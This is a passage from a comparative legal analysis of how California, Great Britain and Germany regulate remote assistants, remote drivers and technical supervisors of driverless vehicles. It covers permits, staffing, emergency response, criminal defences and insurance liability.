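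An assistant in California thus has more authority than the word suggests, and more ways to cause harm. Stopping in a lane is not always safe. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). That figure does not show how many of the crashes followed a remote command, but it does show that a car that brakes unexpectedly can be hit from behind. The power to stop the car also lets an injured person argue that an assistant who was looking at the car when it was about to hit somebody should have stopped it. The assistant would probably answer that the job was to respond to questions and that none had been asked.

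Under the rules, the DMV learns more about the information assistants receive. A company that applies for a driverless permit must describe the camera feeds and other data that reach the assistant and explain how they help the assistant stay aware of the situation. It must report average and maximum latencies, explain how it tested its operations at those delays, and supply photographs of the screens, joysticks, keyboards or steering wheels its remote staff use. The DMV sets no limit on latency, and companies can withhold confidential business information from the public. Regulators should still receive latency figures that some companies would not give Senator Edward J. Markey. His office found that Tesla and Aurora provided neither average nor worst-case latency to his inquiry.

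### Tesla's remote control at 10 miles per hour

Tesla's "remote assistance operators" are a good test of the new definitions because they do several kinds of work under that one job title. In a letter to Markey dated March 26, 2026, Tesla said they answer requests from the car or its passengers. Tesla employs all of them directly, in Austin and in Palo Alto, California.

| What Tesla's staff can do | Probable category in California | Reason |
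|---|---|---|
| Change the destination or a point along the route | Remote assistant | Choosing where to go is not part of the dynamic driving task |
| Advise the car or change its path | Probably remote assistant | The software would still steer and brake |
| Nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards | Unclear | It depends on whether the software controls the movement and can refuse it |
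| Take direct control | Remote driver | The person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time |

Tesla says direct control is a last resort, used when every other option has failed and the car is in a bad position. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla describes a slightly stricter rule, under which direct input begins only when the car is stationary. The system also checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before it accepts commands.

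These limits don't change the category, because the DMV's definition has no minimum speed and no exception for emergencies. A Tesla employee who drives a driverless car out of a junction in San Francisco at 5 miles per hour is a remote driver and needs a permit. This seems right, because a car at 10 miles per hour covers 4.5 metres a second, which is fast enough to injure a pedestrian. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, the car would travel another 1.3 metres before the operator saw somebody step out. Tesla's reply does not answer Markey's question about crashes and near misses involving remote staff.

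A claim against such a remote driver would be simpler than the claim against the agent in Novi. A remote driver owes other road users much the same care as any other driver, and nobody could plausibly describe steering as advice. Tesla would be vicariously liable for careless driving because it employs the driver directly, not through a staffing firm. Tesla might still blame a crash on the video or the data link, but it supplies both.

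California requires a company that wants to test without a driver in the seat to certify that its technology is Level 4 or 5. The chair of the SAE committee explained that a driverless vehicle that needs a remote driver to get past an obstacle is Level 3, which raises a question about Tesla's certification. Tesla describes its system as able to drive safely without remote help and direct control as "a redundancy measure in rare cases", which is consistent with Level 4 or 5. Tesla has not disclosed how rare these cases are, though that would be useful evidence.

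The rules may not apply to much of Tesla's present work. Electrek describes the remote operators as a second layer of supervision in addition to a driver in the car. If that driver has to supervise constantly, the car is not an autonomous vehicle under California's definition and the permit rules do not apply. The rules also cover only California's roads, while the Palo Alto staff support the service in Austin. A Palo Alto employee who remotely steered a car in Austin would need no California permit and could not be a "human driver" under the Texas statute. The employee could still be negligent, but neither state's definition of a driver would help the victim much.

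### A police notice to the manufacturer

A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Since July 1, 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 California law, has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. An officer who sees an apparent traffic violation records the time, place, number plate and alleged offence, and confirms that the autonomous technology was engaged. The manufacturer receives the notice and must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous enough for priority review.

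California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a press release, says this allows police to "cite" companies. The word slightly overstates the power, because the notice carries no fine. The notice can start an inquiry in which the DMV may ask for sensor data and video. If the DMV finds a serious problem, it can shrink the company's fleet, limit where or when its cars drive, require a person on board, or suspend the permit. A company with thousands of cars would probably fear these measures more than a fine of a few hundred dollars per violation.

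AB 1777 leaves civil liability largely unchanged. The notice is an allegation and does not prove that the car broke the law, let alone that the company was careless or that the violation injured anyone. It may still help an injured person because it is an independent record, made soon after the event, that the software was driving.

California courts presume negligence when a person's violation of a safety law causes the kind of injury the law exists to prevent. To use that presumption against a robotaxi company, a claimant must show that the company itself broke the law. Another part of the Vehicle Code helps by providing that, if nobody is in the driver's seat, the "operator" is the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage, and a company can count as a person. The claimant therefore starts in a better position than the family in Texas, where the software is the operator, though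 a court might still hesitate to treat every mistake by the software as a violation by the company.

The notice does not identify a remote assistant. If the Austin incident had happened in San Francisco, the officer would not have had to record whether a remote worker had played any part. The DMV could ask, but it would first have to suspect that one had.

Remote driving fits neither of the operating modes defined in California's rules. A vehicle is in "autonomous mode" when its automated driving system performs the driving task, and in "conventional mode" when a person physically in the driver's seat controls it. If a remotely driven car ran a red light, an officer could not truthfully confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged. The DMV defines a driver as whoever drives or has actual physical control of the vehicle when it is not in autonomous mode, so the officer could presumably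 ticket the remote driver, but would first have to identify that person.

### What the person on the emergency line must see and control

AB 1777 also added section 38751 to the Vehicle Code, which sets out what a remote human must be able to do when a firefighter or police officer needs help with a driverless car. The company must monitor every vehicle continuously and keep an emergency telephone line open. A "remote human operator" must answer the line within 30 seconds and have "situational awareness" of all the autonomous vehicles on public roads. The operator must also be able to immobilise a vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Each car needs a voice link that lets an official standing beside it reach a remote human operator within 30 seconds. When officials order vehicles out of an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet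 to leave or avoid it.

This comes unusually close to writing the conditions of meaningful oversight into a statute. Situational awareness covers information, the power to immobilise covers authority, and the 30-second limit at least restricts how long an official waits. The DMV's training rules cover skill. However, the section is about responding to officials, so nobody on the emergency line has to notice a dangerous manoeuvre and intervene before an official calls.

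The statute does not define situational awareness. Psychologists generally use the term for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, and nobody could do that for a thousand cars at once. A company will probably argue that a map of the fleet, with live video available on demand, is enough. The DMV's regulation makes that argument easier by requiring awareness of "the autonomous vehicle", meaning the one the call is about.

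The DMV's version also loosens the statute's requirement that the person who answers be able to stop the car. It requires "remote operations support personnel" to answer and separately requires that such personnel include somebody who can immobilise the vehicle. The term covers customer support and dispatching, so on this reading a call-centre worker could take the call and then look for a colleague able to stop the car. The statute prevails if the two conflict. A company that relied on the looser wording might fare badly with a jury if a car had blocked a fire engine while staff transferred the call.

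During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, the Assembly Committee on Transportation reports. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo later said that many cars had sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at dead traffic lights, and that the surge had caused a backlog. Even if all of its roughly 70 remote assistants nationwide had handled only these stops, each would have had about 23.

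Section 38751 was not yet in force. Even if it had been, a company could have met the 30-second standard by hiring more people to answer phones while the queue of waiting cars grew. The power cut persuaded some legislators that California needed staffing rules as well.

### From staffing ratios to a duty to respond

Senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246 originally treated remote assistants and remote drivers alike. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a legislative tracker's page, still summarizes what appears to be an early version, which would have required one remote worker for every three robotaxis. By May 18, 2026, the proposed ratio was one to five, and the Assembly's transportation committee then recommended removing it. Governor Newsom signed the final version on September 30, and it takes effect on July 1, 2028.

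| Subject | Bill as amended on May 18 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be in the United States | Assistants, remote drivers and field technicians | Remote drivers |
| Licence | A California licence for all three groups | For remote drivers, a licence valid for driving in California |
| Staffing | At least one remote worker for every five robotaxis | No ratio, but staff must be able to respond immediately |
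| Public figures | How often remote staff or technicians took control | Technicians' response times and the handling of incidents |

The committee's analysis objected that the bill would have shut Americans in other states out of these jobs, because a person generally has to live in California to get a California licence. It added that the US Supreme Court tends to be sceptical of state residency requirements for employment. It also accepted the industry's view that assistants should not need any US licence, because they do not perform the driving task. The final wording avoids the residency problem because a licence from another state, such as Michigan, is normally valid for driving in California.

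The committee considered a study by Bogg and Birrell of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise. Supervisors did best with five vehicles and could manage up to nine for short periods before they began to miss things. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a fault and taking over unnecessarily. The one-to-three ratio might therefore have made supervision worse.

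The study is a poor guide to Waymo's staffing because its subjects watched vehicles continuously, and Waymo's assistants do not. At one assistant to five cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 600 people on duty. Most of them would have little to do on a quiet afternoon, yet 600 might not be enough during a power cut. The committee was right to reject a fixed number. But when it also argued that the state should first see how the 30-second rule worked, it overlooked the difference between answering an official's call and answering a car's request.

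The signed law addresses the problem more directly. Its additions to section 38751 require a company to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in its own planning. The company must also have enough assistants and drivers to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents" for which somebody requests their support. There is an exception when wider telecommunications failures outside the company's control compromise the car's mobile connection. After another power cut, a company would want to blame the mobile network, so a city would want to check whether the requests had got through and waited in a queue.

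Other duties still apply to assistants. If a commercial robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, as with Zoox's purpose-built vehicle, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off and keep it still. The DMV may not allow a vehicle that fails this requirement into service. When an official decides that an assistant or remote driver cannot deal with a problem, the company must immediately send a local incident technician, who can move or tow the car on the spot.

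The rule on location and licences does not cover remote assistants. In its findings at the start of the law, the legislature still states that people "providing remote input" must be in the United States, to reduce the risk of delay, but the operative section applies only to remote drivers. The finding is probably left over from the earlier bill and cannot be enforced on its own. A claimant's lawyer might still quote it as evidence that a careful company would not have put its assistants abroad, although a judge could reply that the legislature considered that rule and dropped it.

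A second drafting flaw is that SB 1246 defines a remote driver as somebody who performs the "fallback", whereas the DMV's definition also covers ordinary driving. Tesla could therefore argue that an employee who moves a working but badly placed car is not performing a fallback, since nothing has failed. A court would probably reject that argument, because the statutory definition applies only to the chapter on incidents. The location and licence rule is in a different chapter with no definition of its own, so the DMV's broader definition would probably apply.

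### Unions, first responders and the industry

The union SEIU California sponsored the bill, and other unions and organisations representing firefighters, police chiefs and highway patrol officers supported it. Their best argument was the practical problem of stranded vehicles. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, describes an autonomous vehicle that became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. Nobody could redirect it, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. San Francisco's county transportation agency had already complained in January 2023 about stalled cars blocking lanes for minutes to hours, when it asked state regulators to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city.

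SEIU also argued that because autonomous vehicles replace American drivers, the new jobs, including remote assistance, should be in the United States. This is a legitimate aim for a union, but it concerns employment rather than safety. The strongest safety evidence for the bill concerned stalled cars and unanswered calls, which would have been just as dangerous if every assistant had worked in California.

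The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association opposed the bill, as did Tesla, Zoox, Nuro and Aurora. The association argued that no other state had comparable requirements and that the legislature should let the DMV's new rules and AB 1777 take effect first. The timing objection was reasonable in June, when section 38751 was days from taking effect. It is weaker against the final law, which leaves two full years to see how the earlier rules work.

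The industry also avoided a disclosure it had resisted elsewhere. The May version would have made public monthly figures on how often remote staff took control of vehicles, which is close to the number all seven companies refused to give Markey. The committee considered this unnecessary because the DMV already collects reports of system failures. But a car can stop and request help when no system has failed, as the one in Austin did, so those reports will not show how much the fleet depends on people.

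### Penalties for cities and damages for victims

Only a city attorney or county counsel can seek the new civil penalties, and the money goes to the city or county. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or to warn local authorities about a fleetwide breakdown, and up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician. The court must consider how serious the interference was and whether it had happened before, and may consider causes beyond the company's control. The law sets no penalty of this kind for using a remote driver based abroad.

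None of these rules compensates people who are harmed. Suppose a stalled robotaxi blocks an ambulance, the emergency line rings for four minutes before anyone answers, and the patient dies. The city might collect a penalty if the car stayed there long enough, but the patient's family would have to sue for negligence. They could point to the missed 30-second deadline as evidence that the company was careless. Proving causation would be much harder, because they would need to show that the patient would probably have lived if the ambulance had arrived a few minutes earlier. If they won, the company should be able to pay, since California requires a company to show that it can pay $5 million in judgments before it may test autonomous vehicles, and to show proof of financial responsibility before it deploys them.

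Federal law could change parts of this arrangement. Markey's staff found no federal standards for remote assistance and urged policymakers to set some. Waymo told Markey that it wanted Congress to enact a national framework for autonomous vehicles, which might override state rules. Federal law already overrides state vehicle-safety standards that conflict with federal ones. An earlier version of the bill would have had the highway patrol approve the design of manual override systems. The committee's analysis raised this problem, and the final law dropped that role. Driver licensing has traditionally been left to the states, so unless Congress intervenes, the rule on where remote drivers work and what licence they hold is probably safer from challenge than any rule on how the vehicle must be built.

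## Great Britain's plan to limit the remote driver's liability

The Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, published *Remote Driving* in 2023 at the request of the Department for Transport. *Remote Driving* recommends licensing the company that employs the drivers, whereas California checks drivers individually through permits and driving records. It also recommends making an insurer pay anyone the drivers injure, and giving drivers a defence to criminal charges when a careful driver in their position would have done no better. Parliament has since passed a major law on self-driving vehicles, but it does not include this defence.

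### One driver responsible for the whole car

British law does not expressly require a driver to be inside the vehicle, but it has few rules written for remote drivers. Regulation 104 of the rules on vehicle construction and use requires a driver to have "proper control" and a full view of the road ahead. It is unclear whether someone who watches a screen and shares the driving with software has proper control. Regulation 107 forbids leaving a vehicle unattended with its engine running, and a driver who is miles away probably isn't attending it.

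This uncertainty deters cautious companies. Insurers' representatives told the Commission that several insurers had turned down trials with remote drivers because it was unclear whether the trials were legal. But a less cautious company could open a remote driving centre without a licence or an inspection, as long as its vehicles were not obviously dangerous.

The law also places most of the blame on the individual. Drivers are responsible for the tyres, the load and children's seat belts as well as the driving. If a sensor failed and the car killed a cyclist, prosecutors could charge its remote driver with causing death by dangerous driving, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The motoring offences that apply to the employer are minor. For example, using a vehicle in a dangerous condition carries a maximum fine of £2,500. Prosecutors could also charge the employer under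 health and safety law, but they rarely do so after road accidents.

A remote assistant runs much less risk. Employees must take reasonable care at work for other people's safety, but the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces that duty, seldom prosecutes them when the employer is mainly to blame. A manslaughter charge would require conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad".

A worker's exposure to prosecution therefore depends heavily on whether the job makes them a driver or an assistant. The Commission counts anyone who steers, brakes or accelerates as a driver. It also counts anyone who monitors the vehicle or the road in order to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention, so a supervisor whose only control is an emergency stop would be a driver. The agent in Novi, who only answered a question, would be an assistant. A Californian assistant who can stop the car would also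 be an assistant in Britain, unless the job included watching for when to stop it.

### A licence for the company

As a stopgap, the Commission proposed banning remote driving from beyond line of sight unless there was a safety driver in the car or the company had a vehicle special order. A vehicle special order is an individual exemption from the construction and use rules, and the government can attach conditions to it.

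In the longer term, a licensed company would have to oversee every remotely driven vehicle. A company that ran self-driving vehicles could cover remote driving under the same licence. One that only drove ordinary cars remotely, perhaps to deliver hire cars to customers, would need a new licence as an "entity for remote driving operation".

An applicant would have to be reputable, financially sound, competent and based in Great Britain. It would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its operation is safe. The safety case would cover the network, what the vehicle does if the link fails, workstation design, and staff training and rest. Leaving out or misstating safety information would be a crime. The regulator could inspect control centres, impose fines, order changes and withdraw the licence.

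These requirements cover most of the conditions for meaningful oversight. They apply to the party that can meet them rather than the remote driver, who can't buy a better network or redesign the screen.

Respondents to the Commission's consultation disagreed about how strict the company's duties should be. Transport for London thought a duty to take "reasonable care" over the connection was too weak for something so essential. Developers thought other duties, such as maintenance, were too strict. The Commission decided the regulator should set each company's duties as conditions of its licence. That is sensible for a new technology, but it leaves the regulator to settle the disagreement.

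Some developers had considered putting their drivers in Estonia or Belarus, partly to save money. The Commission would make it a crime to drive on British roads from abroad unless Britain had an agreement with the other country that allowed effective enforcement. British police could seize the car, but they can't breathalyse a driver in Minsk in time, and British inspectors have no right to enter the building where he works. Companies suggested that a licence and a physical presence in Britain would be enough. This would make it easier to fine the company, but not to find out whether the driver was drunk. Like California's SB 1246, the proposed ban applies to remote drivers but not to remote assistants.

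### The proposed defence

The defence would cover all traffic offences. A remote driver working for a licensed company would be not guilty if a competent and careful driver in the same circumstances would not have been aware of the problem or would not have avoided the offence. The driver would need to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution would then have to disprove both grounds beyond reasonable doubt.

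The words "in the same circumstances" would change the law. Courts normally hold learners and experienced drivers to the same standard, although Parliament made an exception in 2022 for specially trained police drivers. The Commission would compare the defendant with a careful remote driver who had the same signal and workstation, however poor.

One of the plan's examples is a car with bald tyres. Colleagues at the depot should have checked the tyres but did not, and the remote driver had no way of knowing. At present, the driver is still guilty because the offence does not depend on knowledge. Under the plan, the driver would be acquitted, but the company would still be guilty of using the car.

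The Commission first suggested complete immunity for matters such as tyres and loads that were beyond the driver's knowledge and control. Respondents pointed out that sensors can report low tyre pressure or an unfastened seat belt, and that a driver who sees the warning can stop. The Commission accepted this and replaced the immunity with the defence. It also based the test on what a careful driver would have known, so a driver who ignores a clear warning on the screen cannot use the defence.

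### The 2024 Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is based on a separate report that the English and Scottish Law Commissions published in 2022. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if it can travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or monitors it in order to intervene immediately. The Act divides responsibility between two kinds of company, though one business may be both.

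| Person or company | Main responsibility | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer | How the vehicle drives, and whether it still passes the test | Notices, fines, or loss of the vehicle's authorisation |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | Detecting and dealing with problems on journeys that need no responsible person in the vehicle | Notices, fines, or loss of the licence |
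| User-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who may have to take over | Driving after taking over, and some duties that do not involve driving | Prosecution, but generally not for how the vehicle drove itself |
| Remote driver | The same as any other driver | Prosecution under ordinary traffic law |

When a self-driving vehicle does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, such as passing a red light, the regulator can penalise the company. This power is stronger than California's notice of noncompliance, which carries no fine. The regulator can also issue a compliance notice, which orders a company to correct a failure, or a redress notice, which orders it to put things right for people who have suffered from one. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, even "inconvenience" or "annoyance" to road users can be enough for a redress notice.

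Companies can also face prosecution for misleading regulators about safety. A company that reported that its vehicles stopped within one second of losing contact with the control centre, when its own tests showed three, could be guilty even if no accident followed. The Act has a more serious offence for cases involving death or serious injury. These offences matter to remote staff because they depend on such figures and usually can't check them.

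The Act protects the user-in-charge, who must be in the vehicle, from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. It gives remote drivers no similar protection. It also does not create the separate licence for companies that only drive ordinary cars remotely.

The government has taken up part of the Commission's advice in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a Department for Transport call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to March 2026. It treats remote driving that supports a self-driving feature as something an operator's licence could cover. The department asked whether remote drivers should be allowed to recover a broken-down vehicle, steer around an unusual obstacle, or routinely drive a lorry between the motorway and its depot. It also asked what training remote drivers should have and what hours they should work. Germany, by contrast, already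 has rules for remote driving.

### The insurer pays first

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, in force since April 2021, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident "when driving itself", its insurer must pay for the damage. The victim has to prove that the vehicle caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. Goudkamp, a legal scholar, considers the Act by far the most significant UK development on civil liability for automated vehicles.

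Compensation for personal injury has no limit, and the insurer must cover damage to other people's property up to £1.2 million. A court can reduce the payment if the victim was partly at fault. After settling, the insurer can recover what it paid from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as another motorist or the manufacturer.

The rule does not apply when a person is driving remotely. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist while driving itself, the insurer pays, but if a remote driver was steering, the cyclist has to prove fault. The distinction could be hard to apply when the connection is poor and control passes between the driver and the software several times in a few seconds.

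The Commission would remove this distinction by requiring one insurance policy for self-driving, remote driving and failed handovers between them. The policy would also cover harm caused by hackers or terrorists who took control of a vehicle. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers and is funded by motor insurers, had objected to passing that unlimited risk on to ordinary motorists. The Commission agreed, and suggested the government could act as insurer of last resort if cover became hard to obtain.

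### A connection that freezes near a crossing

Suppose a company uses remote drivers to deliver ordinary hire cars. One car is travelling at 20 miles per hour, 20 metres from a zebra crossing, when the connection freezes. Its driver still sees an empty road on her screen when a man steps onto the crossing. The car's software should brake as soon as it loses contact, but it waits two seconds, during which the car travels about 18 metres. The car needs about another 6 metres to stop, so it hits the man and breaks his hip.

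Under current law, a person injured by a remotely driven hire car would normally claim against the driver and her employer. Compulsory insurance covers the driver's negligence, but she may not have been negligent, in which case the company isn't vicariously liable either. The injured person could allege that the company itself was careless in relying on its network and software, and the company would reply that it had tested both. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 would not help, because an ordinary hire car is not an automated vehicle.

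He would find it harder to recover damages from the other possible defendants. A network provider rarely promises that its service will never fail, and respondents told the Commission that proving its fault might be impossible. A product liability claim over the braking software would require expensive experts, and the developer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Insurers often pay in such cases because it is hard to prove that a defect could not have been discovered, but he could not count on that. If he sued the wrong company, paying its legal costs could use up his damages.

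The remote driver could be charged with causing serious injury by careless driving, though a court would probably take the sudden failure into account. The Commission discusses a case in which a motorist's lights failed on a motorway and he hit an unlit vehicle on the hard shoulder. Judges quashed his conviction. The remote driver might also be charged with failing to give way at the crossing. In *Burns v Bidder* (1967), the High Court held that a driver was not guilty of that offence when his brakes suddenly failed through no fault of his own. The remote driver's lawyer would argue that a frozen connection should be treated the same way. She has a good chance of acquittal, but she would have to wait for a court to apply these older cases to remote driving.

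The company has no remote driving licence that could be revoked. It might face a minor charge over the condition of the car or, less likely, a health and safety prosecution. If its insurer paid the victim, the insurer could seek a contribution from the network provider or the developer, but it would have to prove that they were also liable to the victim.

The Commission's plan would change each person's position:

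- **The victim** would claim from the insurer and would not need to know that the connection had frozen.
- **The driver** would use the logs to show that a careful driver with the same picture would not have avoided the collision.
- **The company** would have to explain to its regulator why the software waited two seconds and whether the safety case had disclosed this. It could be fined or lose its licence.
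- **The insurer** could pursue the developer or the network provider. The Commission saw little point in its suing its own customer, and expected it to raise the company's premium instead.

The developer's liability would still depend on proof of a defect. But an insurer can afford the experts needed to prove one, and the company would have a duty to share the data needed to decide the claim fairly.

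That data would have to cover more than the last few seconds. Event recorders built to the US standard kept only the five seconds before a crash, but an American study cited by the Commission found that investigators need 20 seconds to understand 90 percent of accidents. Even 20 seconds would not show whether the connection had frozen earlier in the trip. The Commission left the details to the regulator but would have companies keep basic data for at least 39 months, three months more than the usual three-year limit for bringing an injury claim. The insurer should ask for the data early, because its right to recover begins only when it settles with the victim, which may be after those 39 months.

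### Does protecting the driver weaken care?

Some respondents worried that the defence would lower road safety standards. The Commission replied that the defence protects a remote driver only from liability for the company's failures. If a remote driver cannot perform a safety duty, the company must find another way to fulfil it. Whenever the defence succeeds, or prosecutors drop a case because of it, the regulator should investigate the company.

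The hire car example would support the Commission if the connection had already frozen twice on the same trip and the driver had carried on without reporting it. A careful remote driver would probably have pulled over, so the defence would fail. She would remain responsible for choosing to continue, but not for the two seconds in which she could do nothing. The threat of prosecution probably could not have made those two seconds safer.

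The plan is weaker on the company's responsibility. Because the court would compare the driver with somebody using the same equipment, worse equipment would make an acquittal more likely. That is fair to the driver, but unless the regulator acts against the company, nobody will be held responsible for the equipment. The Commission limited the defence to drivers for licensed companies, so at least drivers would not be protected before their companies were regulated. Parliament should keep that condition if it adopts the defence.

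Insurance may not put much pressure on companies to be careful at first. Higher premiums encourage care only if insurers can tell safe companies from dangerous ones, and insurers have little experience with remote driving because so few companies do it. Suing the driver would not add much pressure, since few employees could pay for a serious injury.

Another objection is that the insurance rule treats similar victims differently. A pedestrian who suffers the same injury but was hit by an ordinary motorist must still prove negligence. The Commission's best answer is that a pedestrian can often describe what a motorist did wrong, but can't investigate a control centre, a mobile network and a braking program. This is a good reason to help victims of remote driving, but it doesn't explain why someone hit by an ordinary car with a hidden defect shouldn't get the same help.

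### Pilot services in 2026

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. The government expects to bring in the rest in late 2027 but has allowed pilot services to start earlier. The Act's rules on passenger permits took effect on May 15, 2026, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026). Applications opened a week later. In *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026), the government named the British company Wayve as a possible operator and said that passengers might be able to book rides before the end of the year. Road Safety GB's article of the same title (2026) also named Waymo.

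The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) tightly restricts remote driving. A vehicle does not qualify if somebody has to control or monitor it for safety while it drives itself, and remote assistance must be "limited to advice only". A company needs a vehicle special order and, for a taxi service, a permit and the consent of the local licensing authority. It must report the most serious incidents within 24 hours and supply evidence about latency, staff training, working hours and where its staff work.

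The government must also list each pilot vehicle as an automated vehicle under the 2018 Act, so the insurer has to pay if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. That should hold even if a remote assistant's bad advice contributed, because an assistant does not control the vehicle. The family of a child hit by a robotaxi in circumstances like those in Austin would therefore have a much easier claim in Britain than in Texas, because they would not have to prove that the agent was careless or that a safer design was feasible.

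Restricting assistants to advice would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, because the agent gave only advice. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport wrote that assistance tasks "should not be safety critical", but judging whether a school bus is loading children is safety-critical. The department also asked how many vehicles one assistant should support and what training assistants need. It plans to have the detailed rules ready by the second half of 2027. Those rules could require a vehicle to treat an assistant's answer more cautiously when a mistake could hurt somebody.

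## Germany, Japan and China: laws that name a remote supervisor

Germany already restricts how driverless vehicles act on a remote worker's instructions. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required a driverless vehicle to stop when it cannot continue lawfully, propose a manoeuvre, and wait for approval from a person the Act calls the technical supervisor. Japan and China also require someone to supervise driverless services, often remotely, but the German rules specify in more detail what that person must decide.

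### A supervisor who does not drive

The 2021 amendment provided for "no driver" and "no remote driving", according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). It kept a human supervisor, in line with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Only the vehicle's own functions steer it, according to the federal government's explanation of the law, *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*.

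The Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can switch off the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. A company therefore cannot name itself as supervisor. The vehicle must be able to drive within an approved area without constant monitoring, so the supervisor is much closer to SAE's remote assistant than to its remote driver.

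The supervisor has four duties. The supervisor must assess manoeuvres and release them if they are safe, switch off the autonomous function immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and respond to the vehicle's reports about its condition. If the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately.

When the autonomous function is switched off, the vehicle must stop itself in the safest possible place and turn on its hazard lights. Passengers can trigger the same stop.

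The supervisor may do this at any time, but is expressly required to do it only when the vehicle signals the need. If a supervisor saw a child run towards the vehicle and did nothing because no signal had appeared, the Act's list of duties would not clearly cover that failure, though a court might still find it negligent under general law.

### Engineers and their helpers

A separate ordinance, the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets the supervisor's qualifications. A supervisor must have a degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, vehicle, electrical or aerospace engineering, complete the manufacturer's training, hold a driving licence for that class of vehicle and pass a check of criminal and driving records. The Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und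 anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) shows that parliament's 2026 amendment to the ordinance changed only the section on testing.

An engineering degree is useful for some of this work. After a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must find out why before letting it continue, and must record the result. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must drive the vehicle manually until someone repairs it. A degree in electrical engineering does not help much with judging traffic hazards, such as whether a parked van might be hiding a cyclist.

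The ordinance also lets supervisors delegate, with the company's consent, to helpers who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. Helpers need no degree, but they must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Those who release manoeuvres also need a driving licence. In a large control centre, most releases might therefore come from helpers, with an engineer available for difficult cases. This seems sensible, and the annual test is probably better evidence of the relevant skill than the degree.

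Neither the Act nor the ordinance's section on supervisors limits how many vehicles one person may supervise, but the duty to contact passengers immediately partly restricts the number. If a network failure stopped 50 occupied vehicles at once, one supervisor could not speak to everyone immediately, and the company must ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. The company must also provide suitable rooms and computer systems.

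### Releasing a manoeuvre and answering a question

Suppose a lorry is unloading in a narrow Hamburg street, and the only way past it crosses a solid white line. A driverless shuttle must stop, because continuing would break traffic law. It then proposes crossing the line and sends the supervisor data about the scene.

The supervisor must release the manoeuvre once the system has displayed it, provided that the supervisor can assess the situation from the data and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the lorry hides the oncoming lane, the supervisor cannot make that assessment and has no duty to release the manoeuvre, so the shuttle stays where it is.

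A second procedure covers situations that the software cannot handle for other reasons, such as when a construction worker is directing traffic by hand. The vehicle must prompt the supervisor for a manoeuvre early enough to leave time for a decision. The supervisor chooses the manoeuvre, but the vehicle carries it out and must first check whether it would endanger anyone. If it would, the vehicle must go into a minimal risk condition instead.

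Waymo's agent in Novi answered a yes-or-no question about a bus, whereas a German supervisor would have to approve driving past it. Requiring approval of the maneuver makes the consequences of the decision much clearer to the person making it. It also makes uncertainty easier to handle, because a supervisor who cannot tell what is happening can withhold approval, while someone facing a yes-or-no prompt may feel obliged to choose.

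The German procedure has weaknesses too. The Act requires enough data for an assessment but does not specify camera angles, picture quality or the maximum age of an image. A supervisor may not realise that something is missing, for example when a delayed picture shows an empty crossing that someone has since entered. The duty to release a safe manoeuvre "as soon as" the conditions are met could also encourage supervisors to rush, particularly if their employer times each release. The vehicle can reject a dangerous instruction only if it has detected the person in danger.

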